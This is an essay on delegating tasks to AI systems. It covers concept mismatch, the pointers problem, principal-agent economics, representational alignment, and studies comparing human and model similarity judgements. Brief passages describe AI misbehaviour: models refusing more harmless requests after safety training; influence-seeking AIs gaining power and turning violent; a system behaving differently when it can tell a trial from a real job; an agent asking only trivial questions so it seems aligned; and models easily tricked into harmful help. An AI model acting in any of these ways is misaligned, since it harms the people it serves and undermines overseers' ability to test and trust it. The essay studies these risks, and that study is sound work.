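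The participants were also told that notches are hard to see and that a walker might not be paying attention to them. The experiment therefore shows that people can allow for somebody else's construal once they know what she might have missed, though even then 30 in 100 failed. It doesn't show that they would do so unprompted. The joint method had the same advantage, since the researchers had built in the possibility of overlooking notches. They acknowledge that real settings contain countless features a person might overlook, and that a hard-coded list would not be enough.

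Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, studied how to infer what someone overlooks from how they act. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits of attention, each making 125 trips through a small grid of ice patches, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover the habits from the routes. A tendency to ignore cones was easier to detect than a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was ten times the penalty for hitting a cone, so even drivers inclined to overlook parked cars usually had reason to consider them, and the habit left little trace in their routes. An observer may therefore have the most trouble detecting the blind spots that could do the most damage. The drivers were simulated even in a later test on real road scenes, and the observer already knew their goals.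 Inferring attention and goals together would be harder.

### How large the error can be

How much worse off might Alice be if an assistant acted on the wrong inference? Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, had proved a limit for a related case, such as a self-driving car that learns from demonstrations on a car that handles differently. Rane and colleagues apply it to construals:

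|v_joint − v_reward-only| ≤ γ × |R|max / (1 − γ)² × d

The left side is the gap between how well the person does, by her true rewards, when the agent infers her construal and when it ignores it. The discount γ is a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count, and |R|max is the largest reward or penalty available in a single step. The mismatch *d* measures how much the person's picture of the world differs from the real world. For each situation and action, it adds up how much the two differ in the probability of each possible next situation, then takes the largest total.

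With a discount of 0.9, a maximum reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the limit is 0.9 × 1/0.01 × 0.1 = 9. That mismatch arises if she thinks a door opens 95% of the time when it always opens. Total values in this setting lie between −10 and 10, so no gap could exceed 20. The limit for this tiny error about one door is nearly half the largest possible gap.

This is an upper limit, and the actual gap may be zero, for example if Alice never goes near the door. Viano and colleagues show that no smaller limit would hold in every case. But with these numbers, the limit is uninformative once the mismatch exceeds about 0.22, because it is then above 20, and no gap can be larger than 20. Alice is certain that an open door is locked, so her mismatch is 2, the largest possible, and the formula gives a limit of 180.

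The two settings don't match exactly either, because Viano and colleagues' expert acts in a world that really works differently, while Alice acts in the real city with a wrong picture of it. The formula is more useful for showing what determines the danger. Like the loss in the attic, it depends on the worst single disagreement and on how much is at stake, and an average similarity score shows neither.

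### When the agent's model has no place for what the principal values

Alice's observer has both the bakery and the unlocked building in its model of the city, so it only needs to consider that her model may be missing one of them. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes a harder case, in which the person values something that may have no counterpart in the agent's model.

His argument starts from the fact that people mostly value things they infer rather than sense directly. Light reaches a woman's eyes, and from it her mind infers trees, cars and other people who may be happy or unhappy. Statisticians call such inferred quantities latent variables. She wants strangers to be happy, not just to look happy to her. She also cares about people she will never meet, although her behavior can't reveal this if nothing she does affects them.

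Suppose an AI tries to learn its principal's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. One of the worlds contains a genocide in a remote country. She will mark that world down only if the pictures reveal the genocide, for example by showing a news broadcast about it. The AI may therefore learn that she wants to keep mass killings out of the news, and the harder it searches for worlds she ranks highly, the more likely it is to find one with a well-hidden atrocity.

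A principal's values are defined in terms of her own model of the world, which makes it hard for an AI to aim at what she values instead of her estimate of it. Wentworth's example is someone who cares whether ghosts are happy. An AI that adopts her model will make bad predictions, because there are no ghosts. If it uses its own model, her values refer to something that model doesn't contain. The AI needs a translation between the two models, and finding one is the pointers problem.

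De Blanc gave an early formal version of the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which considers an agent that replaces its own model with a better one. If U assigns a value to each state in the old model, and φ maps each state in the new model to one in the old, then U(φ(x)) assigns a value to each new state x. Choosing φ is the hard part, and De Blanc wanted the structure of the two models to determine it, so that each could simulate the other as closely as possible.

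The structure of two models may not settle how to translate values between them. A man's duties might all rest on keeping his ancestors content, while an AI's model includes graves, ceremonies and living relatives but no ancestors with feelings. The AI could translate "the ancestors are content" as "the family tends the graves", or it could decide that no state of the world matches contented ancestors, in which case it would assign no value to anything the man does for them. If he came to believe that his ancestors were gone, he might keep the ceremonies for his family's sake or give them up, so the right translation depends partly on him.

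A review posted under *The Pointers Problem* objects that the person is a learner too, and doesn't have one fixed model that a better one would simply replace. The reviewer proposes that the person's values attach to a loose picture of the world that many detailed theories could fill in, and that each theory comes with a map back to that picture. This would explain how people's values can survive a change in their beliefs. It would also require the AI to choose a theory that fills in the person's picture, not just one that predicts well.

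*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves when one agent's concept is certain to have a translation in another's model. The proof covers two agents who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, and whose latent variables each account for every connection between those parts. One agent can be sure of finding her variable in the other's model, whatever that model is, only if she could work out the variable's value from either part alone.

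The temperature of a gas passes this test. You can measure it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once you know it, you can't learn anything more about one portion by examining another. An agent without the word "temperature" would still need the same information to explain why distant portions match. The theorem also holds approximately for concepts that nearly pass the test. It doesn't guarantee a translation for concepts that fail, though one may still exist.

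### Which steps need a machine

Very little so far depends on the agent being an AI. The nephew and his aunt are both human, and so were the 30 participants who misjudged what a walker wanted. Wentworth and Lorell describe the translation problem as arising between people from different cultures as well as between people and AI systems. An offer that the principal's model can't accommodate could also arise between humans. For example, a modern doctor would struggle to get meaningful consent to genetic engineering from someone who lived a thousand years ago.

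The reward-only method's mistake comes from its design. A person who sees Alice walk past the bakery can wonder whether she has noticed the door, or ask her, but a program that considers only different rewards can't infer that she hasn't noticed it, however much data it has. Rane and colleagues' joint method fixes this for notches, so not all machines have this flaw.

The extreme form of the pointers problem seems to need a nonhuman mind that predicts the world better than people do but divides it into categories no human culture has used. Developers can also directly adjust an AI system's internal representations, which one person can't do to another. This lets them test whether making those representations more like a person's changes what the system does.

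### Do more human-like representations help a system learn human values?

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) gives the example of a household robot that learns from its owner's reactions. When the robot is penalized for stealing candy, it should conclude that the owner would object to worse thefts too, without trying them. Whether it does depends on which actions it treats as similar.

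In their simplest case, the robot knows the scores of two actions, *y*₁ and *y*₂, and has to guess the score of a new one:

guess = c × (*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + p)

Here *c* is how similar the new action is to each of the old ones, and *p* is how similar the old ones are to each other. Suppose stealing candy scored −2, stealing a bicycle scored −3, and *p* is 0.5. If the owner puts shoplifting's similarity to each of them at 0.6, she will guess that it scores −2. A robot that puts the similarity at 0.1 will guess about −0.3, and may try shoplifting to find out its actual score.

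The researchers tested the idea with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. They had 20 language models judge how similar the actions were, and gave each model's judgements to a simple learning program that could not change them. The program practiced on 25 of the actions with people's moral ratings as feedback, then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Programs given similarity judgements closer to people's chose better-rated actions in both phases. Similarities between practiced and new actions mattered more than similarities among the practiced ones.

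The pattern held for nearly all of ten kinds of rating, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, where human-like similarities made no significant difference on new actions. The researchers suspect that difficulty depends too much on the individual for an average person's similarities to help. In a control test that rewarded the program for the length of an action's description, human-like similarities did not work best.

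Earlier simulations also showed that a poor enough set of similarities is worse than none, because the program draws false lessons from each penalty. But the ideal similarities in those simulations came from the moral scores the program had to learn, so they were bound to help. The test with human ratings doesn't have that flaw, but it only compares existing models, and a model with human-like similarities may be a better language model in general.

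A language model also generalizes from one value to another during training. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) started from 66 values in the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its models. They trained models on one value at a time and measured how this changed the models' adherence to the others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would promote the other (correlation 0.05). Similarity between the models' internal activity when they applied the two values predicted this much better (0.45). Someone who writes down the values she wants may therefore get side effects that she couldn't have foreseen from the wording. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, training for empathy made models more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

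This gap between a description and what guides behavior also occurs in people. Durstewitz and Buehler found that people's own definitions of a plant or a jacket barely helped to predict their choices. Liu and colleagues compared models with one another rather than with people, so we can't tell from their result whether more human-like representations would have fewer side effects.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, changed models' internal representations directly. They first tested whether the representations in 23 models matched human judgements of how typical an action is of a moral category. People judge killing, for example, to be a more typical case of harm than a slap. Across ten moral categories, the correlation between the representations and human judgements averaged 0.37 and never exceeded 0.55. They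 then trained four models in two ways on the same 251,334 human judgements. One method rewarded right answers to moral questions, while the other adjusted which actions the model represented as similar, without using the answers.

Training on answers made the models good at moral questions but left their internal similarities almost unchanged, as Oktar and colleagues had suggested it might. These models also became easier to trick into helping with harmful requests. Training on similarities improved the moral answers only modestly but made all four models harder to trick.

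Part of that gain may have had little to do with human concepts. When Li and colleagues shuffled the judgements so they no longer matched the actions, similarity training still produced between a fifth and two thirds of the improvement on one of the main tests, depending on the model. They had picked the shuffled versions that came closest to human similarities, so this was not a clean control. Three of the four models trained on the real judgements also refused more harmless requests, which suggests some of the improvement came from greater caution.

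## What keeps delegation between people working, and does it carry over to AI?

Two people can mean different things by "penguin" without noticing, yet errands often turn out well. This is partly because most errands don't involve the cases where the two people's concepts differ. People also have ways of catching a misunderstanding early or limiting the harm it does, and these are easy to overlook because they are so ordinary.

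The friend with the cast-iron pan could have asked whether the black film was meant to come off. Even if he knew nothing about seasoning, he would have saved the pan by following the common rule that a guest doesn't scrub his host's belongings with steel wool without permission. If he had been a professional cleaner, the owner could have made him pay for the damage or warned her neighbours about him, and expecting that would have given him a reason to be careful. He also had only one kitchen for one afternoon, so he could do only limited harm by misunderstanding "clean".

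These remedies depend on different things about the agent. Asking helps only if he has a doubt, and the friend had none. Rules about other people's property work even when he has no doubt, provided he knows them and cares about them. Courts and reputation work if he has something to lose. Limiting what he can access works regardless of what he thinks.

### Merging two private languages

In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Weber and Camerer reported a laboratory test of how quickly people can resolve differences in meaning by talking. They wanted to explain why most corporate mergers fail, and suspected that firms underestimate how much trouble their different ways of talking and working cause.

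Two students had the same 16 photographs of offices. In each round, the experimenter showed one student, the "manager", eight of them in a set order. The manager then described them so that the other student, the "employee", could pick the same eight in the same order. Each student earned a dollar per round minus a third of a cent per second, so a 60-second round paid each of them 80 cents. Because their interests coincided, the experiment is an unusually clear example of difficulty caused by language alone.

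One pair first described a picture as three people looking at charts on two computers, and gave details of the people's ties and hair. After several rounds, they just said "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same picture "Woman sitting, smiling" or "Guy hunching". Another pair called a picture "Uday Rao" because someone in it looked like a professor who taught them both.

After 20 rounds, the researchers merged two pairs. One manager now described pictures to a familiar partner and to an employee from the other pair, who had never heard of Uday Rao. The average times over 11 such sessions were:

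| Stage | Average time in seconds |
|---|---|
| First round of all | 249 |
| Last five rounds before the merger | 52 |
| First five rounds after the merger | 111 |
| Next five rounds | 61 |

The merger slowed the familiar partners too, because they had to wait while the manager found new descriptions. In the first merged round, the familiar partners took 114 seconds and the newcomers 146, but by the fourth round both took about 80. Five groups of three that had worked together from the start were as fast as the original pairs, so the extra person doesn't explain the delay.

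The participants repaired most of the damage by talking, within about five rounds, but they had underestimated how much there would be. After seeing how fast both pairs were before the merger, they predicted an average of 69 seconds for the ten merged rounds. The actual average was 86, and 33 of the 43 predictions were too optimistic. They also blamed the slowdown more on the people from the other pair than on the clash between the pairs' codes. A principal who makes that mistake may replace a good agent when an explanation would have been enough.

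In *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*, Feiler and Camerer (2010) had participants bid the extra payment they would want for joining a merged group. The bids as a whole implied a fairly accurate view of the cost of joining, but the two lowest bidders, who got the places, were too optimistic. People deciding whether to hand work to an AI may sort themselves in the same way, so that the first to do it underestimate the trouble involved.

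The photograph task is limited as evidence about AI because the pairs used different labels for nearly the same concepts. Everyone already agreed on what a tie was and which side was left, so a manager whose code failed could fall back on those words. Talking resolves such a difference by letting people return to concepts they share, so it would work less well with an agent that shared fewer of them. The experimenter had also fixed the right answer in advance, whereas the friend with the steel wool got no sign that he was wrong.

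### What economists mean by agency

Economists have a large theory of what goes wrong when one person acts for another, and most of it concerns what the principal can't see. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, sorts these information gaps into three kinds. With *hidden action*, the principal can't observe what the agent does. For example, a customer who orders groceries online can't see the grocer choosing the lettuce that is about to expire. With *hidden knowledge*, also called hidden information, the agent knows something the principal doesn't, as when a mechanic knows which parts of a customer's car need replacing and the customer doesn't. With *non-verifiability*, both know the truth, but no outsider, such as a court, can confirm it.

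These gaps are expensive even when nobody cheats. Suppose a shopkeeper hires a salesman who makes a sale 80% of the time if he works hard and 40% of the time if he idles. Hard work costs him the equivalent of $20 in effort. If she could watch him, she could pay $20 for hard work and nothing for idling. Since she can't, she offers a bonus *b* for a sale, and he will work only if

0.8*b* − 20 ≥ 0.4*b*

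so the bonus has to be at least $50. He then earns $40 on average for $20 worth of effort, and the extra $20 is his agency rent.

Competition won't necessarily remove the rent. Rival salesmen would bid against each other until no rent was left if they could pay $20 up front for the job. But if they have no money, the shopkeeper can't offer a smaller bonus instead, because whoever took the job would idle. The size of rents in practice depends partly on how hard the work is to monitor and how much the agents compete.

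The shopkeeper and the salesman agree completely about what a sale is. This kind of agreement is an unstated assumption of the standard models. In them, both parties can describe every action and outcome in the same terms and disagree only about which they prefer or how much effort to make, so the models don't cover the case of the spoiled pan.

LaCroix thinks the theory applies more widely than this, because it depends more on information than on interests. If the principal can see everything, she can write a contract that rewards only what she wants, and the agent's contrary wishes do her no harm. But he may still fail her when they want the same thing, if they have different information. In LaCroix's toy case, the principal picks a number, and both of them win a prize if the agent guesses it. A difference in values is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a principal-agent problem.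 The pan example is a version of this game in which the agent has to guess what the owner means by "clean".

The part of this argument about contracts depends on the principal having power as well as knowledge. She needs something the agent wants or some way to punish him. A householder who knows exactly what a burglar wants can't offer him a contract that makes him leave. A principal with complete information about a very powerful AI might be in the same position.

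### When the principal can't picture what the agent might do

A small branch of the theory, on contracting under unawareness, drops the assumption that both parties can picture the same actions. In one such model, an employer hires a worker without realizing that he can improve his short-term results at the expense of her future profits. Some invented numbers show how this turns out. The owner of a bakery pays her manager 10% of this year's profit, and she believes that he has only the first two of these options:

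| What the manager does | Profit this year | His pay less his effort | Loss next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works hard | 100 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 0 |
| Idles | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Works hard and skips oven maintenance | 130 | 13 − 4 = 9 | 80 |

The contract looks sound to the principal, because the agent seems to do better by working hard and she expects to keep 90. Instead, he skips the maintenance. She keeps 117 this year but loses 80 when the ovens fail, which leaves her with 37. The agent gains because he knows of an action that she doesn't, and she discovers the harm only after signing.

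The manager presumably knows that she would object, so their differing interests contribute to the damage. But a manager who had never heard of oven maintenance would ruin the ovens just as thoroughly, without any bad intentions. In both cases, her remedy would be to learn that ovens need maintenance and write it into the agreement.

Economists who work on contracts have found little to learn from models in which the principal overlooks something, because the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. A defender of the theory replied that supply and demand is also simple, and very useful. He added that if unawareness explained a large share of real failures of delegation, economists would have good reason to model it. On his view, anyone who thinks economics can't handle AI has to show that people's unawareness of what an AI might do differs in kind or scale from an ordinary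 employer's unawareness. That is a fair challenge, but no model can show whether a particular principal has overlooked something disastrous, because the modeller has to decide that before starting.

### Hanson, Christiano and the size of rents

The economist Robin Hanson used this literature to argue against a scenario described by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In the scenario, people delegate more and more to AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want. Some systems also seek influence for its own sake. Eventually AIs have more say over the future than people do, and the influence-seeking ones may turn to violence. Hanson read this as predicting agency rents so large that delegation leaves people far worse off than before, and he thought the economic evidence counted strongly against rents of that size.

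Christiano answered that his scenario needs only ordinary rents, because the harm comes later, from what the AIs do with what they have earned. If an employee uses a normal bonus to buy a gun and shoots his employer, economists would still count his rent as small, because shooting her wasn't part of the job. The theory measures what an agent can gain by doing the work badly or expensively, but doesn't cover how he spends the proceeds.

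The two men do agree that AIs would get rich through rents. Without rents, the wealth that AIs produce would go to their owners, so the size of the rents matters. Rents should be higher for work that is harder to monitor and lower where there is more competition. Competition among AIs could be fierce, since copying a program is much easier than training another worker. An AI system may also have no way to save anything if its operator switches it off after each job.

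The older fear associated with Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom is of accidents, in which an AI does something catastrophic that its designers never considered. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine asked to reverse ocean acidification. It develops a catalyst that does so very quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nearly all principal-agent models exclude this sort of accident because they assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. These models predict only modest losses, but that is no evidence that such accidents are unlikely.

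Economists have also written very little about principals who are less capable than their agents. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, focuses on this case, comparing an AI's principal to a child who must hire an adult to run a company. The child can ask the applicants anything, but an honest manager and a crook may give equally impressive answers about how they would handle the company's debts, and the child can't tell which answer is sound. Asking questions is little use to a principal who can't judge the replies, even if both parties understand every word the same way.

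### The part of the contract that nobody writes down

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, had a different objection to Hanson. He argued that principal-agent theory assumes someone can enforce contracts, and that courts and police may be unable to enforce them against an advanced AI. A reader of the exchange thought this misread the comparison, because the "contract" is a metaphor for what people have set the AI to want. On this reading, no outside enforcement is needed, since an AI that wants something has good reason to go on wanting it.

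If an AI's motives are its contract, people don't have to enforce the contract, but drafting it well becomes much harder. A judge can read into a human contract what both parties obviously meant, but the AI will act on whatever its contract contains, including the mistakes. Developers of today's language models train a model and then find out what it does, rather than writing out its motives, so it may have motives that nobody chose.

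*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) starts from the gaps that human contracts always have. People can't foresee every circumstance, and drafting a term for one they do foresee sometimes isn't worth the cost. They leave out other terms because no court could check whether anyone had kept them. The reward functions engineers write for machines have gaps for much the same reasons.

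Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each box. Later, somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't account for vases. A woman hired on the same terms, paid per box with no mention of vases, would walk around it.

She does so because her agreement has implied terms as well as written ones. Custom and law supply the implied terms for any contract made in her community, so her employer doesn't have to think of them. If she broke the vase, she might have to pay for it, or lose her job and find it harder to get another. She might also feel ashamed.

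Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a complete list of such norms would be as impossible to write as a complete contract. If the boxes hold equipment that injured people need urgently, perhaps the person carrying them should let the vase break. If those same people hold the vase sacred and believe that breaking it will hinder their recovery, perhaps she shouldn't. A machine would need to predict whether the people around it would judge its action wrong, and incur a penalty whenever it predicts that they would. This penalty would be a fairly natural counterpart to guilt, whereas Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think fines and lost jobs would be hard to carry over to a machine.

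They also borrow a result from the economics of jobs with several parts. If an employer can count boxes but can't easily measure care, paying more per box will get her more boxes but less care, so she may do better with a weaker incentive. Similarly, a developer who trains an AI system hard on whatever is easiest to score risks making it worse at everything that isn't scored.

### How much of this do language models already have?

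When that paper appeared, it was natural to imagine an AI agent as a robot with a reward function and no knowledge of the world outside its room. Current language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, which includes many accounts of broken vases. Asked whether to knock over a vase to save time, such a model will answer no, and it can explain how medical supplies in the boxes might change the answer. It seems to have learned to predict disapproval, at least for norms that people often write about, without anyone specifically building in that ability.

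An AI system can't learn from general reading what one particular principal cares about. No book mentions the shoebox of letters in the aunt's attic. Her nephew didn't know about it either, but he has known her all his life and might have paused over a box of old envelopes. An AI system with access to years of her correspondence could know more about the letters than he does, but one that has just started working for her would know only that people tend to value old letters.

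An AI may also predict disapproval without giving it enough weight. In Li and colleagues' experiment, training on moral questions made models better at answering them but easier to trick into helping with harmful requests. This suggests that a model can know a norm without reliably acting on it. People also break norms they know, which is one reason they have courts. But a court that deals with an AI's mistake will penalize the company that built or used it, which gives the company a reason to improve the next version. Losing customers adds to that pressure. These pressures do lead to corrections, but more slowly than a cleaner's fear of losing her job does.

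LaCroix argued in 2022 that people had overlooked the most important repair, which is language. Language lets a principal combine familiar words into new instructions that are as specific as she likes. It also lets people praise, blame and gossip, which keeps shared norms in force. He concluded that an AI without language could not be robustly aligned with anyone, and that people couldn't assume machines would have it. He thought language models such as GPT-3 handled syntax impressively, but that their users supplied all the meaning.

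This no longer describes what people can do with language models. A principal can now explain to a model what seasoning is and have it adjust its plan for the kitchen. Whether the model understands her in some deeper sense matters less for delegation than whether her explanation changes what it does. LaCroix never claimed that language was enough for alignment, so this doesn't undermine his main argument. He also worried that if full command of language required human-level intelligence, people might be unable to align a system until they had already built one they couldn't control. That worry looks weaker now, because fluent models appeared while they were still much worse than people at many tasks, and developers have been able to practise aligning them.

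Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of good alignment, if human intervention sets back a badly aligned system more than a well aligned one. Similarly, a manager who plans to skip the oven maintenance has more to lose by raising the subject than one who doesn't. The sign is useful only while that condition holds, and an agent that asks about trivial things and keeps quiet about important ones could make it misleading.

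### Handing over one decision or all of them

People regularly delegate to agents whose aims differ somewhat from their own. They pay financial advisers whose fees they would rather avoid, and see doctors who spend less time with them than they would like. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026) ask when such delegation is rational. They consider how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how close its values are to the principal's, and what range of choices it has.

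In one of their examples, a box holds −5, 3 or 8 points with equal probability. The principal may open it and take what's inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. Opening it gives her 2 points on average, so on her own she would open it. An agent offers to decide for her, and he learns one of the two values that the box *doesn't* hold. If he shared her values, he would leave the box shut on learning that it didn't hold the 8, and her average would rise to about 2.33. But he is equally likely to value opening it at 4 points more than she does or at 3 points less, so he opens some boxes that he should leave shut and leaves some shut that he should open. If he decides, she averages about 1.92. His knowledge gains her 0.33 points but his bias loses her 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

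An agent's greater reach can make delegation worthwhile. In another example, the agent has the same values as the principal and knows no more than she does, but she can reach only three boxes, while he can reach those and two better ones. If each available box is equally likely to come up, she averages about 0.67 points alone and 1.9 by delegating to him. She would still do better by delegating if he kept one point each time. Greater reach can also make delegation worse, because an agent with more options may have some terrible ones.

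Herrmann and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it is rational for a principal to let an agent make *every* decision only if she would agree with his ranking of the possible acts once she knew what he believed and wanted. If they would still disagree, there is some choice she would expect to make better herself. But she can accept a good deal of misalignment when she delegates only one kind of choice, or the mix of choices she is likely to face.

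In this framework, both parties rank the same list of outcomes. A principal who knows that her agent likes bare metal can allow for that preference, but she can't assign a number to an outcome she can't describe. The mathematics therefore works better for value differences than for concept mismatch. It still supports the old practice of trusting a new agent with one kind of job before trusting him with others.

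In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) similarly expects alignment to get harder as AI systems become more general and as more people with conflicting values depend on them. He describes AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold, as comparatively easy to align because scientists could state its narrow target formally and few people had a direct stake in what it did. He bases his expectation on the structure of the problem and doesn't present it as a measured trend.

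He also complicates the idea that there is a single principal. Developers of predictive policing software may aim to reduce crime, but they train it on arrest records, which reflect where the police have already been looking. The software sends officers back to the same districts, they make more arrests there, and the new records seem to confirm the prediction. The people in those districts bear the consequences but have little chance to correct the system. Asking back doesn't help them, because the software wouldn't be asking them.

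### Repairs that a human agent doesn't offer

An aunt who wants to know how her nephew would clear out an attic can't test him on a thousand attics first. The principal of an AI system can do roughly that by running copies of the system on simulated versions of the job. If each trial has the same chance *p* of a serious mistake, the chance of no serious mistakes in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of one mistake per thousand trials, 3,000 trials would all go well only about 5% of the time, so a clean record over that many trials is good evidence that the true rate is lower.

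That evidence covers only jobs like the trials. If none of the imitation attics contained love letters in a shoebox, the clean record doesn't show how the system would handle them. A system that could tell a trial from a real job might also behave differently in each. And a thousand copies of one system could all throw out the same kind of thing, while a thousand nephews would differ slightly in what they considered junk.

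Researchers can also examine an AI system's internal representations, and even alter them, as Li and colleagues did. Examining them might reveal a mismatch before it shows up in the system's work, but only if researchers can interpret the representations, and LaCroix stresses how opaque large networks remain to their users.

| Repair | Between people | With an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asking before acting | Works if the agent has a doubt and the principal can judge the answer | Available with language models, on the same two conditions |
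| Settling on terms in conversation | Fast: Weber and Camerer's merged groups regained most of their speed in about five rounds | Available, but weaker wherever the two share too few concepts to fall back on |
| Norms that fill gaps in instructions | Custom and law supply them, and guilt and penalties back them up | Available as knowledge, weaker as a guide to action |
| Courts and reputation | Act directly on the agent | Weaker: they act on the company behind the system |
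| Limits on what one agent can do | One person can do only so much in a day | Available if people restrict the system's tools and permissions, weaker when many copies do the same job |
| Trials before the real job | Few, and the agent usually knows about them | Stronger: thousands of trials are possible, though only for situations that someone thought to include |
| Inspecting and changing the agent's internal representations | Not available to an employer | Stronger, as far as researchers can interpret what they find |

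## Are an AI's concepts further from a person's than another person's are?

Explaining what you mean works best with someone who already shares most of your concepts, so it matters how far an AI system's concepts are from its principal's. If an AI system agrees with people on 61% of questions and people agree with each other on 62% of them, the system is about as good a match for a person as another person is, even though 61% sounds low.

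Researchers have compared AI systems' concepts with people's using colours, photographs and words. The language models they tested often came close to the range found among people, while some networks trained only on photographs fell well outside it.

### Matching colours without their names

The usual way to compare two sets of similarity ratings is to correlate them, but a high correlation can hide large differences between them. Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) used a stricter test in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*. In their data, 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness rated how different pairs of colours look, from a set of 93, on a scale from 0 to 7. They then asked two OpenAI language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate the same pairs. The models never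 saw the colours, only their web codes, such as FF0000 for pure red.

The test removes the names of the colours and tries to recover them from the ratings alone. Suppose one person rates red and pink 1 apart, pink and green 6 apart, and red and green 7 apart. A second person's ratings carry no names, and put A and B 6 apart, B and C 1 apart, and A and C 7 apart. The only matching that fits is C for red, B for pink and A for green. With 93 colours, a computer searches for the matching that makes this sum as small as possible:

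Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² × Γ_ik × Γ_jl

Here D_ij is how different the first group finds colours *i* and *j*, and D′_kl is how different the second group finds colours *k* and *l*. Γ_ik is the weight the matching gives to pairing *i* with *k*. The names were then put back to count how many colours had been matched to themselves. Guessing would get about 1 in 93 right.

| Compared with people who have typical colour vision | Correlation | Colours matched to themselves |
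|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB, a standard formula for colour difference | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7.5% |

Measured by correlation, a formula does nearly as well as GPT-4. Without the colour names, the formula does barely better than chance, because it gets the broad layout of the colours right but the details wrong.

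On this test, the colour-blind group is much further from the typical group than GPT-4 is. One reader in the 2024 thread suggested that a serious mismatch between two people takes something like brain damage or a genetic quirk, and red-green colour blindness is a fairly common example of the latter. It seldom stops someone from completing an errand, partly because people who have it usually know they do. A man who can't tell ripe tomatoes from green ones by colour can ask someone or squeeze them.

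In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) repeatedly drew two separate groups of 128 people with typical colour vision from the same data. On average, the computer matched 51% of colours in one group to the same colour in the other, and for 94% the right colour was among the five closest matches. The match rate was slightly higher between two colour-blind groups, at 57%, but only 3.8% between a typical group and a colour-blind group.

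Smaller groups give noisier averages, and noise alone lowers the match, so 91% and 51% don't show that GPT-4 is closer to people than people are to each other. Each person in the study rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs. A group of 128 therefore supplied fewer than five ratings per pair on average, while the full group of 426 used for the comparison with GPT-4 supplied up to about 16.

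Neither study compared one individual with another, the comparison a principal would most want. Masafumi Oizumi, who worked on both, acknowledged this in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) and said his team planned to make that comparison next. GPT-4 had presumably learned mostly from English text, and the participants came from an English-speaking region, so a shared language may explain some of the match. Because the ratings are answers to questions, they don't show whether GPT-4 represents colours internally as people do.

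### Which picture is the odd one out?

Colours are an easy case because a few numbers describe each one fully. For objects, many researchers show people three pictures and ask which is least like the other two. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) points out that this avoids a problem with rating scales, where one person's 5 out of 7 may be another's 3. On a standard set covering 1,854 kinds of object, people disagree so often that even a perfect guesser would match their choices only about 67% of the time.

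Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected new judgements of this kind from 473 people, using three types of question. A coarse question shows three different kinds of thing, such as a lizard, a fern and a lemon. A fine question shows three of the same kind, such as three dogs. A boundary question shows two of one kind and one of another. The researchers tested seven vision networks and two of Google's Gemini models, which handle both text and images. Guessing would score 33%.

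| | Coarse | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among people | 61.9% | 65.9% | 89.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.0% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
| Vision networks as first trained | 35–57% | 41–63% | 70–94% |
| The same networks after training on human-like judgements | 66–69% | 59–63% | 93–94% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been superseded, roughly matches the human figure on two levels and is nearly five points below it on the third. The vision networks' scores vary enormously, and the worst are close to chance on the coarse questions.

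The comparison flatters the models, though. Muttenthaler and colleagues scored each model against the majority answer of the five people who saw a question, and a majority is easier to match than an individual. Suppose 60% of people pick the lizard as the odd one out, 20% the fern and 20% the lemon. Two people chosen at random agree

0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 44%

of the time. A system that always picks the lizard agrees with a random person 60% of the time, and with the majority more often still. This holds for any question, because the chance that two people agree can never exceed the share who give the most popular answer. A system can therefore agree with people more than they agree with one another just by being typical. The retrained networks' scores of up to 69% don't make them more human than humans, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may be further below an ordinary person than the table suggests.

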